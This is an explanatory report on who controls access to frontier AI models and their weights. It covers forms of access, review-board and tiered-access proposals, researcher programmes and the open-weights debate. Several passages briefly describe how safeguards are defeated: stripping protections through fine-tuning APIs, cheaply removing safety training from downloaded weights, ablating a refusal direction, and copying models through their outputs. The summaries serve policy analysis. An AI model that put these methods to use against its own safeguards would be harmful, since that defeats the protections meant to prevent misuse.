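# Expert committees and the control of access to frontier AI models and their weights

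## Forms of access to a model and who grants them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek train these models, and so far each has mostly decided for itself who may use them: the public, paying customers, a few vetted organisations, or only its own staff. Others now want a part in that decision. Researchers at Stanford University proposed a review board in 2022, and in June 2026 the US government used an export order to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Biologists and geneticists have long worked with access committees, which review requests to use a controlled material or dataset and either recommend an answer or decide. Whether frontier models need such a committee, and what it could usefully do, depends first on what the person or organisation asking (the requester) would receive.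 Access by password is easy to withdraw, but a file is close to impossible to take back once shared.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's output becomes useful. RAND, a US research institute that has studied how to protect weights, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

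The computing power needed to run a large model can be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with about 405 billion weights. At its original precision each weight takes two bytes, so the model needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory, spread over 11 or 12 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At early 2025 prices, the chips alone cost roughly $300,000, or $200,000 if each weight is rounded to fit in one byte. Renting chips from a cloud company is often easier. The price would stop a hobbyist but is unlikely to stop a company or a well-funded criminal group, and smaller models distilled from a large one can run on a personal computer.

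Copying the weights file, by contrast, costs very little. Once a developer has published it, platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down the copies they host. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, counts such removals as a real barrier for casual users. But a motivated user can still find a copy uploaded elsewhere, or may already have one on disk.

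An API (application programming interface) lets a user's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive the answers, while the weights stay on those servers. By hosting the model, the developer keeps controls it would not have over a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these controls: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, updating the safeguards, cutting off users, and retiring the model.

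Cutting a user off stops only future use. The user keeps the answers already received and, with enough of them, may train a second model to imitate the original. Request quotas slow this down.

### Structured access and the release gradient

Before 2022, AI researchers mostly discussed access as a question of which papers, code and models to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a model is both information and a tool, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Structured access is any arrangement in which the provider keeps control over who uses a model, how, and for how long.

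Shevlane used a chatbot called DialoGPT to argue against relying on partial publication. Researchers at Microsoft worried about its offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane concluded that no amount of information about a dual-use technology lets a user achieve only the good ends. A provider needs controls on use (who may ask, for what purpose, how often) and on modification and copying, because a user who can retrain the model can train the restrictions away. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI sorted uses into generally safe ones, such as extracting keywords, forbidden ones, such as spam, and a middle group that its staff judged case by case.

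Shevlane acknowledged the objection that such arrangements concentrate power in the developers. He replied that governments or civil-society bodies could set the terms of access, or that a central hub could host many developers' models and employ experts to decide which capabilities to open to whom. Such a hub would come close to an access committee. He also doubted that publishing weights spreads power as much as its defenders hope, because it lets people use the model as they like without giving them a say over how others use it. This seems right, but it does little for a researcher whom a company has refused access.

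*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (such as a chat window), API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open levels let outsiders audit more but leave the developer with less control. Staged release is a schedule; OpenAI, for example, published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The levels describe what a developer releases, usually to many people at once, so a body that judges individual requests needs a slightly different list, with room for cases between an API account and a public download.

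### Six forms of access

Arranged by how much leaves the developer's control, the forms run as follows.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs a test on request | Submit a question or a program and read the results | The whole exchange | Future requests only |
| API access | Send prompts, read outputs, build applications | Prompts and outputs | Close the account, tighten limits, change the model |
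| Fine-tuning through an API | Train a private variant on chosen examples | Training examples and later use | Delete the variant, close the account |
| Hosted weights | Examine or modify the weights in a secure environment, without copying them out | Activity inside the environment | End access, provided nothing has leaked |
| Weights delivered to a named holder | Run and alter the model on the holder's machines | Whatever the holder reports | Very little without the holder's cooperation |
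| Open weights | Run, alter and pass on the model | Almost nothing | Nothing, for copies already made |

In one form of access, the developer runs the test and the outsider never touches the model. Shevlane described a version for safety research in which the researcher submits a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer runs it and returns the findings. DeepMind did something simpler in 2020, when it gave biologists AlphaFold 2's structural predictions for COVID-19 without building them an interface. This is among the safest forms of access, but it is slow, and the researcher has to trust that the developer ran the test faithfully.

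API access takes several forms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call it black-box access when the user sees only outputs (sometimes with the model's written reasoning), and grey-box access when the user also sees some internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Even those probabilities let an outsider estimate the model's size and parts of its design. The risk also depends on the version of the model. An outside tester may need a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, which a malicious tester could use to plan a cyberattack. If a committee approved "API access" without naming the version, it would leave much of the risk undecided.

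Fine-tuning means further training on the user's own examples, for instance to improve a model's command of a minority language. When this is done through an API, the developer runs the training on its own servers and can check the examples first. Toh and Jain cite work in which Zhan and colleagues stripped the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning API, and other work in which Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training with harmless data, so screening will not catch everything. But the provider can still notice the misuse of a fine-tuned model and shut it down, which nobody can do once the weights have been downloaded. Removing the safety training from downloaded weights is also cheap. Lermen and colleagues did it to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

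With hosted weights, a researcher can read the values the model computes on the way to an answer, measure how changes to the weights would alter its output, and retrain it toward a chosen goal. Charnock and colleagues call this white-box access. They argue that it gives the most accurate assessments because it can reveal dangerous capabilities that prompting misses. White-box access also carries the greatest security risk, since a user with enough access to the internals might reconstruct some of the weights. The developer can reduce that risk by offering access through a special API or on its own premises.

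*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes processors with built-in keys that encrypt data leaving the chip, so that an intruder on the server finds only scrambled weights. A remote user can also check that the expected code is running. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that such enclaves were not built for sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries, and proposes a dedicated tamper-resistant device instead. Charnock and colleagues add that existing enclaves require all parties to be online at once and must become more efficient for large computations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to model internals remains highly limited, and access of any kind is at the developer's discretion. Hosted weights therefore remain largely a proposal, and requesters cannot yet count on getting access to them.

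At least one frontier developer has already delivered model weights to a named holder. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. In *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Keating (2026) reported for Vox that an OpenAI representative had brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. Van der Weij quotes this passage on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI describes the installation as a shared resource for researchers across the US nuclear weapons laboratories. One named holder can therefore serve many users, and the holder controls their access from day to day.

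Few holders have that kind of security. Solaiman considered restricted downloads unreliable as a technical barrier because researchers share files within their own circles. She also recalled that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer began offering it in hosted form. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a file format that encrypts the weights, so that a stolen file will not load without the key. This protects less well against authorised holders, whose own computers must decrypt the weights to run the model. Each additional holder also gives thieves another target, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

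Open weights, which anyone may download, have substantial benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to another company, a small laboratory can study a system it could not afford to train, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. But a mistaken release cannot be undone and its effects cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open models as a shared international concern. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concedes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but does not accept this as evidence of safety.

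Open models also limit what any gatekeeper can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that gap persists, a requester who is refused access may be able to download a model of similar ability for free within a year.

### Whether, in what form, and to whom

People arguing about access often treat three decisions as one: whether a developer may release a model at all, in what form, and to whom. Showing that a model is too dangerous to publish does not show whether a hospital should have an API account. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) make a similar distinction in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, separating which parts of a model are available and how they can be used from which groups receive access.

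An access committee like those in biology would mainly choose recipients, and how careful it has to be depends on the form of access. With an API account, it can start with a small quota, monitor use and withdraw access, so a wrong approval need not be a disaster. It can't undo the delivery of weights, so before approving a delivery it has to examine the requester's locks, networks and staff as closely as the purpose of the research. If the weights are open, the committee has no recipients to choose because anyone can download them.

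Developers currently make most of these choices. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academic researchers access to frontier models or the computing to use AI, and frontier laboratories ran six of them. Six of the ten did not state how long access would last. An award also does not guarantee use, because the researcher's own institution can control access too. Lavinda asked her university to clear a 25-seat workspace that she had been awarded, received an automated ticket, and had no substantive answer 18 days later. This is a single case, but a committee that counted approvals would have recorded it as a success.

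There are four options for who decides who gets access to a model. The developer knows its system best and can act at once, because it runs the servers. A government can bind every developer in its territory and has classified intelligence about threats, which companies lack. An independent committee could have expertise that a single company rarely has and no commercial stake in the decision. The fourth option is that nobody decides, as with open weights, so no gatekeeper can shut out a poor university or a rival firm.

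If a committee takes part, its authority may be advisory, meaning that it recommends and someone else decides, or binding, meaning that its decision takes effect without anyone else's approval. Even a binding committee depends on others to carry out its decisions. It needs the developer to switch off an API account, or the holder of delivered weights to delete the file, and it has no sure way to check that the holder has not kept a second copy.

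## The 2022 Stanford proposal for a review board

In the spring of 2022, the developers of large AI models disagreed about how much to share with outside researchers. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release. OpenAI gave the public access through an API, Microsoft gave API access to a restricted group of academics, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. That May, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that developers should not each decide this alone, and they proposed a foundation models review board. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, frontier or not, that others can adapt to many tasks.

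The proposal had two justifications. The first was that a single developer that releases an unsafe and powerful model can harm people everywhere, however careful its competitors are. The proposal acknowledged that the models of 2022 might not justify tight limits, but nobody could say what later ones would do. The second was that developers who don't share what they learn waste effort because each has to discover the same harms, and the public suffers as well. The pressure to move quickly also tempts all of them to invest too little in responsible development.

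### Four questions about a release

Liang and colleagues broke any release down into four questions: what, to whom, when and how.

A developer can release direct or indirect assets. Direct assets let a researcher use an existing model, whether the developer runs the test, opens an API or shares the weights. Indirect assets are things that help someone build a new model, namely a detailed paper, the training code, the training data or computing power. The proposal therefore counts even a paper as a release, because a rich laboratory might rebuild the model from a sufficiently detailed one, though in practice papers leave out too much.

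The proposal groups the people who could receive access to a model into three rings. The innermost ring contains the developer's trusted colleagues, the middle ring contains people who apply after a public call, and the outermost ring contains the general public. The board would handle the middle ring.

When to widen access to a model depends partly on the model itself, for instance on its results in safety tests, and partly on what other models already exist and how long outsiders have had to study this one. Access should widen in stages, each beginning only after the model has met set conditions.

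The proposal's question of "how" to release a model concerns what happens after the release. The proposal says that researchers should be able to report faults publicly, as programmers report software bugs, and that developers should tell users when they change or retire a model.

### Members and procedure

The board's members would need to understand both the models and their effects on society. They would come from universities, companies and civil society, and represent a range of institutions and demographic groups. According to the proposal, the board would also need legitimacy, and the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers. But a board without any developers might get little done and lose touch with reality. The proposal calls for a balance between developers and other members, but doesn't specify the number of seats or who would appoint the members.

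The board would judge each request separately, for a specific researcher, purpose, model, form of access and date. The authors expected general norms to emerge from these decisions. Suppose a university team wants to study memorisation, the tendency of a language model to store passages of its training text and repeat them word for word. The authors mention memorisation as a possible research goal, but the rest of this example is invented. The passages might include private phone numbers or pages of copyrighted books, so the developer has reason both to want the research and to fear it.

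The developer first posts a call for proposals describing the available models and the research it considers most critical. In this case, it offers one large language model and lists privacy among its priorities.

The team replies with a proposal of two or three pages that explains its goal, why the goal matters and what people would learn if the project succeeded. It asks for the weights because it wants to learn which of them hold a memorised passage and whether altering them erases it. It also states a computing budget and attaches results from a smaller model, which strengthen its case. In an ethics statement, the team promises to delete any personal data it extracts and explains how it will protect the weights. It has sent the same proposal to a second developer, so it links the two submissions to let the reviewers coordinate.

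The board's chairs then assign the proposal to at least three reviewers, one of whom is always the developer. Here the others are a professor of machine learning and a privacy specialist from a charity. They judge the scientific merit, the importance of the question and the strength of the ethics statement, and they can question the team during the review. The professor asks how the team will know that a passage came from the training data. The developer does not want the weights to leave its servers, so after some negotiation the team accepts access to hosted weights instead of getting its own copy, and the developer agrees to check suspect passages against the training data. The chairs summarise the reviews and recommend that the developer approve the proposal. They could also have recommended that the developer reject or defer it.

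In the fourth step, the developer alone makes the final decision, choosing from the same three options. It might defer the proposal until its secure environment is ready, or reject it against the board's advice, in which case the team's remaining chance is the second developer. If it approves the proposal, the fifth step is to release the assets, which here means opening the environment to the team.

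The whole process would be public unless there was a compelling reason for confidentiality. The memorisation team might have such a reason, since a full account of its method could show others how to extract private data. The Stanford paper left the board to decide whether to publish proposals, reviews and names.

### The developer's veto and the narrow scope

The independent board could not overrule a developer, but Liang and colleagues argued that the wider community would know if a developer departed from its recommendation. They also expected the discussion to change some developers' minds by bringing out facts the developers had missed. Both effects are plausible for a company that cares what researchers think of it, perhaps because it hopes to hire them.

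But publicity only affects requests that get as far as a recommendation. Since the developer writes the call, it can leave out its best model or an awkward subject, and a developer that posts no call never has a recommendation to overrule. The proposal was motivated by concern about a single reckless developer, but such a developer is also the least likely to take part. The board would do more to reduce the waste that comes from developers working alone.

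The proposal drew on Stanford's experience with an ethics and society review board, which *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes. Researchers there must go through the review to receive certain grants, so they have a strong reason to take the reviewers seriously. Biologists likewise need approval from an institutional biosafety committee before starting certain experiments. The proposed board would have had nothing comparable to withhold from a developer, which already owned the model.

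Rob Reich, a philosopher and one of the four authors, preferred peer pressure to law. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by 'Foundation Models'* reports a talk in which he called government regulation premature because nobody had yet done the ethical thinking needed to write good rules. In the meantime, he said, developers would have to police themselves. He pointed to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, whose pioneers organised a voluntary rule against experiments on human embryos. Journals agreed not to publish scientists who broke it, and scientific bodies promised to exclude them from conferences.

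The Stanford board lacked the leverage over AI companies that journals and conferences have over scientists. Scientists need journals and conferences for their careers, whereas an AI company can announce its results on its own website. Even the leverage of journals and conferences did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from producing gene-edited babies, for which he lost his job and was sentenced to prison.

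The board would also handle only research access. The proposal expressly excludes release to test users and to customers, so a company could refuse the memorisation team and still sell the same model to millions of people without consulting the board. Starting small was part of the plan, and the narrow scope would make the board easier to set up. But it leaves the proposal with no procedure for a bank or a government agency that wants a restricted model for its own use.

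Even for researchers, the five steps leave gaps. They end when the developer releases the assets, so nobody checks what the researcher does next. A researcher who is refused cannot appeal. The reviewers' criteria do not include the security of the requester's computers, even when the request is for a copy of the weights. The proposal acknowledged that many details remained open, and a later draft could have fixed these gaps. The veto would be harder to remove, because the design relies on developers taking part voluntarily.

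### Access schemes in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have set up the board, and the only visible traces of it are the original proposal and reposts. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, announced that the same Stanford centre had later appointed an advisory board. That board advises on an index that scores developers for transparency and does not review access requests.

Two years after the proposal, *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) still recommended that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme. Its survey of six developers found that the companies acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. It also cites Longpre and colleagues, who reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get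 into the company's programmes.

The programs open to any qualified researcher in 2025 and 2026 mostly offer free API credit. OpenAI reopened its Researcher Access Program in February 2025. The program offers up to $1,000 of API credit, which researchers can use over 12 months and only on publicly available models. OpenAI reviews applications every three months. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, academics, other affiliated researchers and nonprofits may apply.

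Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar scheme. It usually awards $1,000 for work on AI safety and alignment, and decisions are made once a month. Anthropic may reject an application for any reason. It sometimes receives thousands in a week, so it does not reply to those it rejects. The scheme gives no exemption from the usage policy to researchers who attack the model to find its weaknesses. They can get one if they already work closely with an Anthropic employee, who can start an internal approval process. This is uncomfortably close to the complaint about OpenAI that Longpre and colleagues recorded.

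The Stanford board would probably struggle with a thousand proposals a month, which would require 3,000 reviews at three reviewers each. But it would not need to review most of them. Anthropic tells applicants that they can buy API credits, so a refusal costs them money but doesn't shut them out. Expert review makes more sense for access that money can't buy. Anthropic's scheme excludes such access, and the company reserves nonpublic models for a very limited number of partners that test them before release.

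OpenAI's larger programme for academics does not use expert review of each project. It began in July 2026, when the company promised 100,000 researchers free access to its advanced models. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reported more than 13,000 applications by August, covering up to 65,000 seats, and said that a lottery among eligible applicants would fill the first 10,000. In November the company raised the total to 200,000. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers the next 50,000 grants to eligible researchers, first come, first served. Each grant is a subscription to a product already on sale, so a lottery or a queue seems a reasonable way to allocate them.

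None of this would help the memorisation team much. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that the programme does not meet a central request from people who study AI itself, which is access to weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting the weights helps prevent misuse. The researchers answer that limited access makes it harder to reproduce results and evaluate models independently. With an API account, the team could prompt the model until it produced a suspicious passage, but it couldn't search the model's weights for that passage or check it against the training data.

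A few specialist organisations get more access. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API that also gave it a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in another pilot, with Google DeepMind, the auditing organisation AVERI could test a model without Google seeing the test prompts.

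These arrangements differ between evaluators, and the shared norms that the Stanford authors wanted have not appeared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessments should work, how much they should cover, or what should happen to the results. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not explain what this means in practice.

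The most ambitious scheme so far began in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, source code and training data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the access of an employee, but Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement confirms that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo's team may interview.

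Apollo's terms with OpenAI come close to the publicity that the Stanford proposal relied on. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to confirm something that Apollo learned from employees and cannot establish independently, Apollo may say so. These rights cover what the assessors can publish once they have access, but OpenAI itself chose the four organisations that received it.

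## Later proposals for tiered access to weights

The Stanford board would have judged each request separately. Several later designs sort models into tiers, each with its own conditions, so that experts can settle the easy cases in advance and concentrate on the few models that worry them. The designs differ on who should set the boundaries between tiers.

Kembery and colleagues gave the field of model access governance its name in 2024. They argue that access can be too loose or too tight. If it is too loose, attackers may use an unprotected old model to break the safeguards of a stronger one, and governments learn less about how people use AI. If it is too tight, useful applications never appear and a few companies hold most of the power. Safety researchers may also miss the years in which models are still weak enough to study without much danger.

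Kembery and colleagues complained that people were deciding these questions from theory, with little data on what each form of access adds, so most of their advice concerned measurement. They recommended that evaluators test models under several forms of access within six months, and that companies publish within a year their criteria for widening access, withdrawing it or refusing release. Companies would also promise to offer some forms of access only if "an appropriate decision channel" judged the risk low, though the proposal left open who should make that judgment.

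### The NTIA report

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on whether the government should restrict open weights. One chapter, *Policy Approaches*, described the possible restrictions. The government could ban the publication of some weights, control their export, license the firms that receive them, require an agency's approval before release, or make developers release their models in stages.

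Such rules might keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons, and stop rival countries from building on American models. But they would make models harder to inspect, slow safety research, and perhaps push investment and talent abroad. If other countries went on publishing comparable weights, the risk would remain. A rule aimed at large models would also not cover the image generators that people already use to make child sexual abuse material, which are far below the size limit.

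NTIA recommended monitoring. In its *Recommendations*, it found too little evidence about marginal risk (the extra risk open weights create, given what people can already do without them) to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. A ban would also have cut off much of the evidence needed for a later decision. For each risk, the government would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each, and prepare responses in advance, which could include restricting access to weights.

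The best closed models would give early warning, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open model, because removing it afterwards may be impossible, so a government would need to decide during this delay.

NTIA's position seems reasonable on the evidence of 2024, but it only works if someone monitors the risks, and NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of them or respond to them effectively. Simple thresholds also go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, was too small to count as a large model under the definition NTIA was using, yet it beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. An expert body could handle such a case better than a fixed threshold, provided it sees the model before release.

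### Who would assign the tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that AI safety institutes take the lead. These government bodies, which test advanced models, would set risk thresholds and test models against specific threats, such as an attack on a power grid. A developer might present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a release is safe enough.

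Most models would stay open under this plan. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let credentialed researchers download the weights, much as biomedical databases release sensitive data to approved scientists. Other users could work with the model in an isolated environment, without a copy of the weights. The researchers who proposed the plan accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, so most of the world would have no access to those models.

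Their main example comes from mid-2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially able to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous. But it shows why the researchers want a common standard, since one company can withhold a model for safety reasons while another publishes one of similar general ability.

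Under this plan, the institutes would set the thresholds, but developers would still build and pay for the verified downloads, so they would probably decide who counts as a credentialed researcher. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* repeats the idea of giving weights to verified users but does not settle who would verify them.

Experts may also disagree about the thresholds. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND. Both found that current systems still required considerable biological expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools, while RAND looked mainly at general-purpose models. RAND's account was also much more urgent. Committees drawn from the two groups might have recommended different policies.

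Thinking Machines, a company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, would leave decisions about access to weights with the developer. It published the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company decided to release them and how it hopes to handle stronger models.

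Access would widen in stages. A limited group would get an API first, then the public would get monitored access, and the weights might be released last or not at all. Before any release of the weights, vetted defenders could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internals. At each stage the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It would consider what the model can do with its safeguards removed and whether defenders have had time to prepare.

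The company tested Inkling itself and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. These versions performed about as well as existing open models on weapons and hacking tasks, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This kind of comparison is weak because every release raises the baseline for the next, so a long series of models could pass, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Thinking Machines says that matching existing models is not sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. But it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. An outside committee would face the same problems,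 though it would have less to gain from a launch.

Toh and Jain want national safety institutes, rather than developers, to assign models to three tiers. An international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes standards for internet protocols. They think the alternatives are worse because developers can classify their own models quickly but nobody checks them, and thresholds written into law are slow and coarse.

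| Tier | Main purpose | Who may use the model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Research, development and business | Depends on capability; stronger models may require registration and identity checks | Open or restricted |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | High-consequence work, such as defence or critical infrastructure | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | No public download |

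Four scores determine a model's tier. Capability (C) draws on training compute, benchmarks and, above all, tests for dangerous abilities. Autonomy (A) runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start further agents. The third score (D) reflects how much damage an error or misuse could do in the model's field. The last (S) combines the declared purpose with the safety record, including whether the safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. Each score points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the model goes into the highest:

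T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Suppose a company offers a tutoring system for schools. Its purpose would place it in tier 1 and its moderate capability in tier 2, but it goes into tier 3 because it can act on outside accounts for days without supervision. The rule stops a company from getting a dangerous system into a lower tier by calling it educational. It also means that a single overestimate is enough to restrict a harmless model, because lower ratings on the other criteria cannot offset it.

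Toh and Jain then write the breadth of access as X, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone), and set a ceiling on it:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The ceiling B cannot rise as capability, autonomy or potential damage increases, and cannot fall as demonstrated safety improves. In practice, the regulator would choose a level of risk it can tolerate, and B would be the broadest access that keeps expected harm within that level. The formula sets no numerical limits, so two institutes could reach quite different ones for the same model. Toh and Jain acknowledge that the science of evaluation is still young.

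Someone would also still have to do much of an access committee's work under these tiers. An organisation that wants a frontier model would have to show a legitimate need, adequate safeguards and responsible management, but Toh and Jain don't say who would review its application or whether it could appeal a refusal.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a much larger project, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models with private companies. The partners would assess the risks before training and test each model during and after training. People in member states could then use the model through a central API. Alternatively, the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member state, and that organization would adapt the model to local needs and run its own API.

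Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. A new international agency would check that the licensees had not copied the weights or trained the model to do dangerous things. The comparison makes the roles clear but understates the difficulty of checking, because inspectors can measure uranium and notice that some is missing, while a thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place.

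The US government would probably make the main decisions, after consulting its allies and the companies. A licence would give an ally more independence than an API account, but countries outside the partnership would have no such right. Belfield leaves the question of how to share the benefits with poorer countries to further research.

### The case for open weights

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Dozens of companies responded with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up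 in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatory companies, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The letter begins with open-source software. In the 1980s many people believed that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Volunteers and companies then built open software that now supports most of the internet and runs in US military systems. This is good evidence that sharing can speed up innovation, but weaker evidence about misuse, because ordinary software seldom gives its users dangerous new abilities, whereas people fear that frontier models will.

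Outside scrutiny is a better argument for releasing weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow a model's refusals are only because they could study open weights. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, found that they could remove refusals by changing a single direction in a model's internal activity. If developers had kept all weights private, they might have found this themselves, but outsiders couldn't have checked it.

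Toh and Jain reply that auditors and other vetted researchers would get structured access to restricted models. This would preserve some of the research but change who can do it. A student with an unusual idea can download an open model the same evening, but a vetting office may never have heard of her or her university. Any committee that replaced open access would need a way for unknown researchers like her to get access.

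The argument from power also concerns countries' unequal access to computing. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), counted only 39 countries that hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the processors that AI needs. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, but they can adapt a smaller open one to their languages and run it without depending on a foreign company.

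Companies may also use safety rules against their competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture. Developers of closed models do stand to gain from restrictions, but many of the letter's signatories have commercial interests too, and Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. The motives on either side therefore do little to settle whether access should be restricted.

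Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the accusation in a company post, where he denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed a US ban on Chinese models. He thought it would protect American companies from competition without stopping bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Instead, he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with chip controls and action against the industrial-scale copying of models through their outputs, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reported.

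Toh and Jain concede more directly that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. Their tiers reduce this concentration without removing it. Open weights for education and much research would help a school or a small company, but not a government that wants a frontier model free of foreign control.

Gomes also thinks restrictions can make the world less safe by pushing people toward smuggled chips, unmonitored copies and foreign providers. He cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The displacement he fears is plausible, but both examples involve people getting around other rules, and nobody has measured what researchers or companies do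 when they are refused a model's weights.

His alternative is to put the controls in the chips. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body, and the most capable models would run only in verified installations that prevent unauthorised copies. Gomes says these rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but the last one plainly would, because nobody could download a frontier model and run it wherever they liked. He also accepts that access limits can reduce real risks when a model's capabilities are extreme, so for the strongest models he is closer to Toh and Jain than the title of his paper suggests. He disagrees with them more about who should hold the controls, and wants several countries to agree before anyone can switch off a chip.

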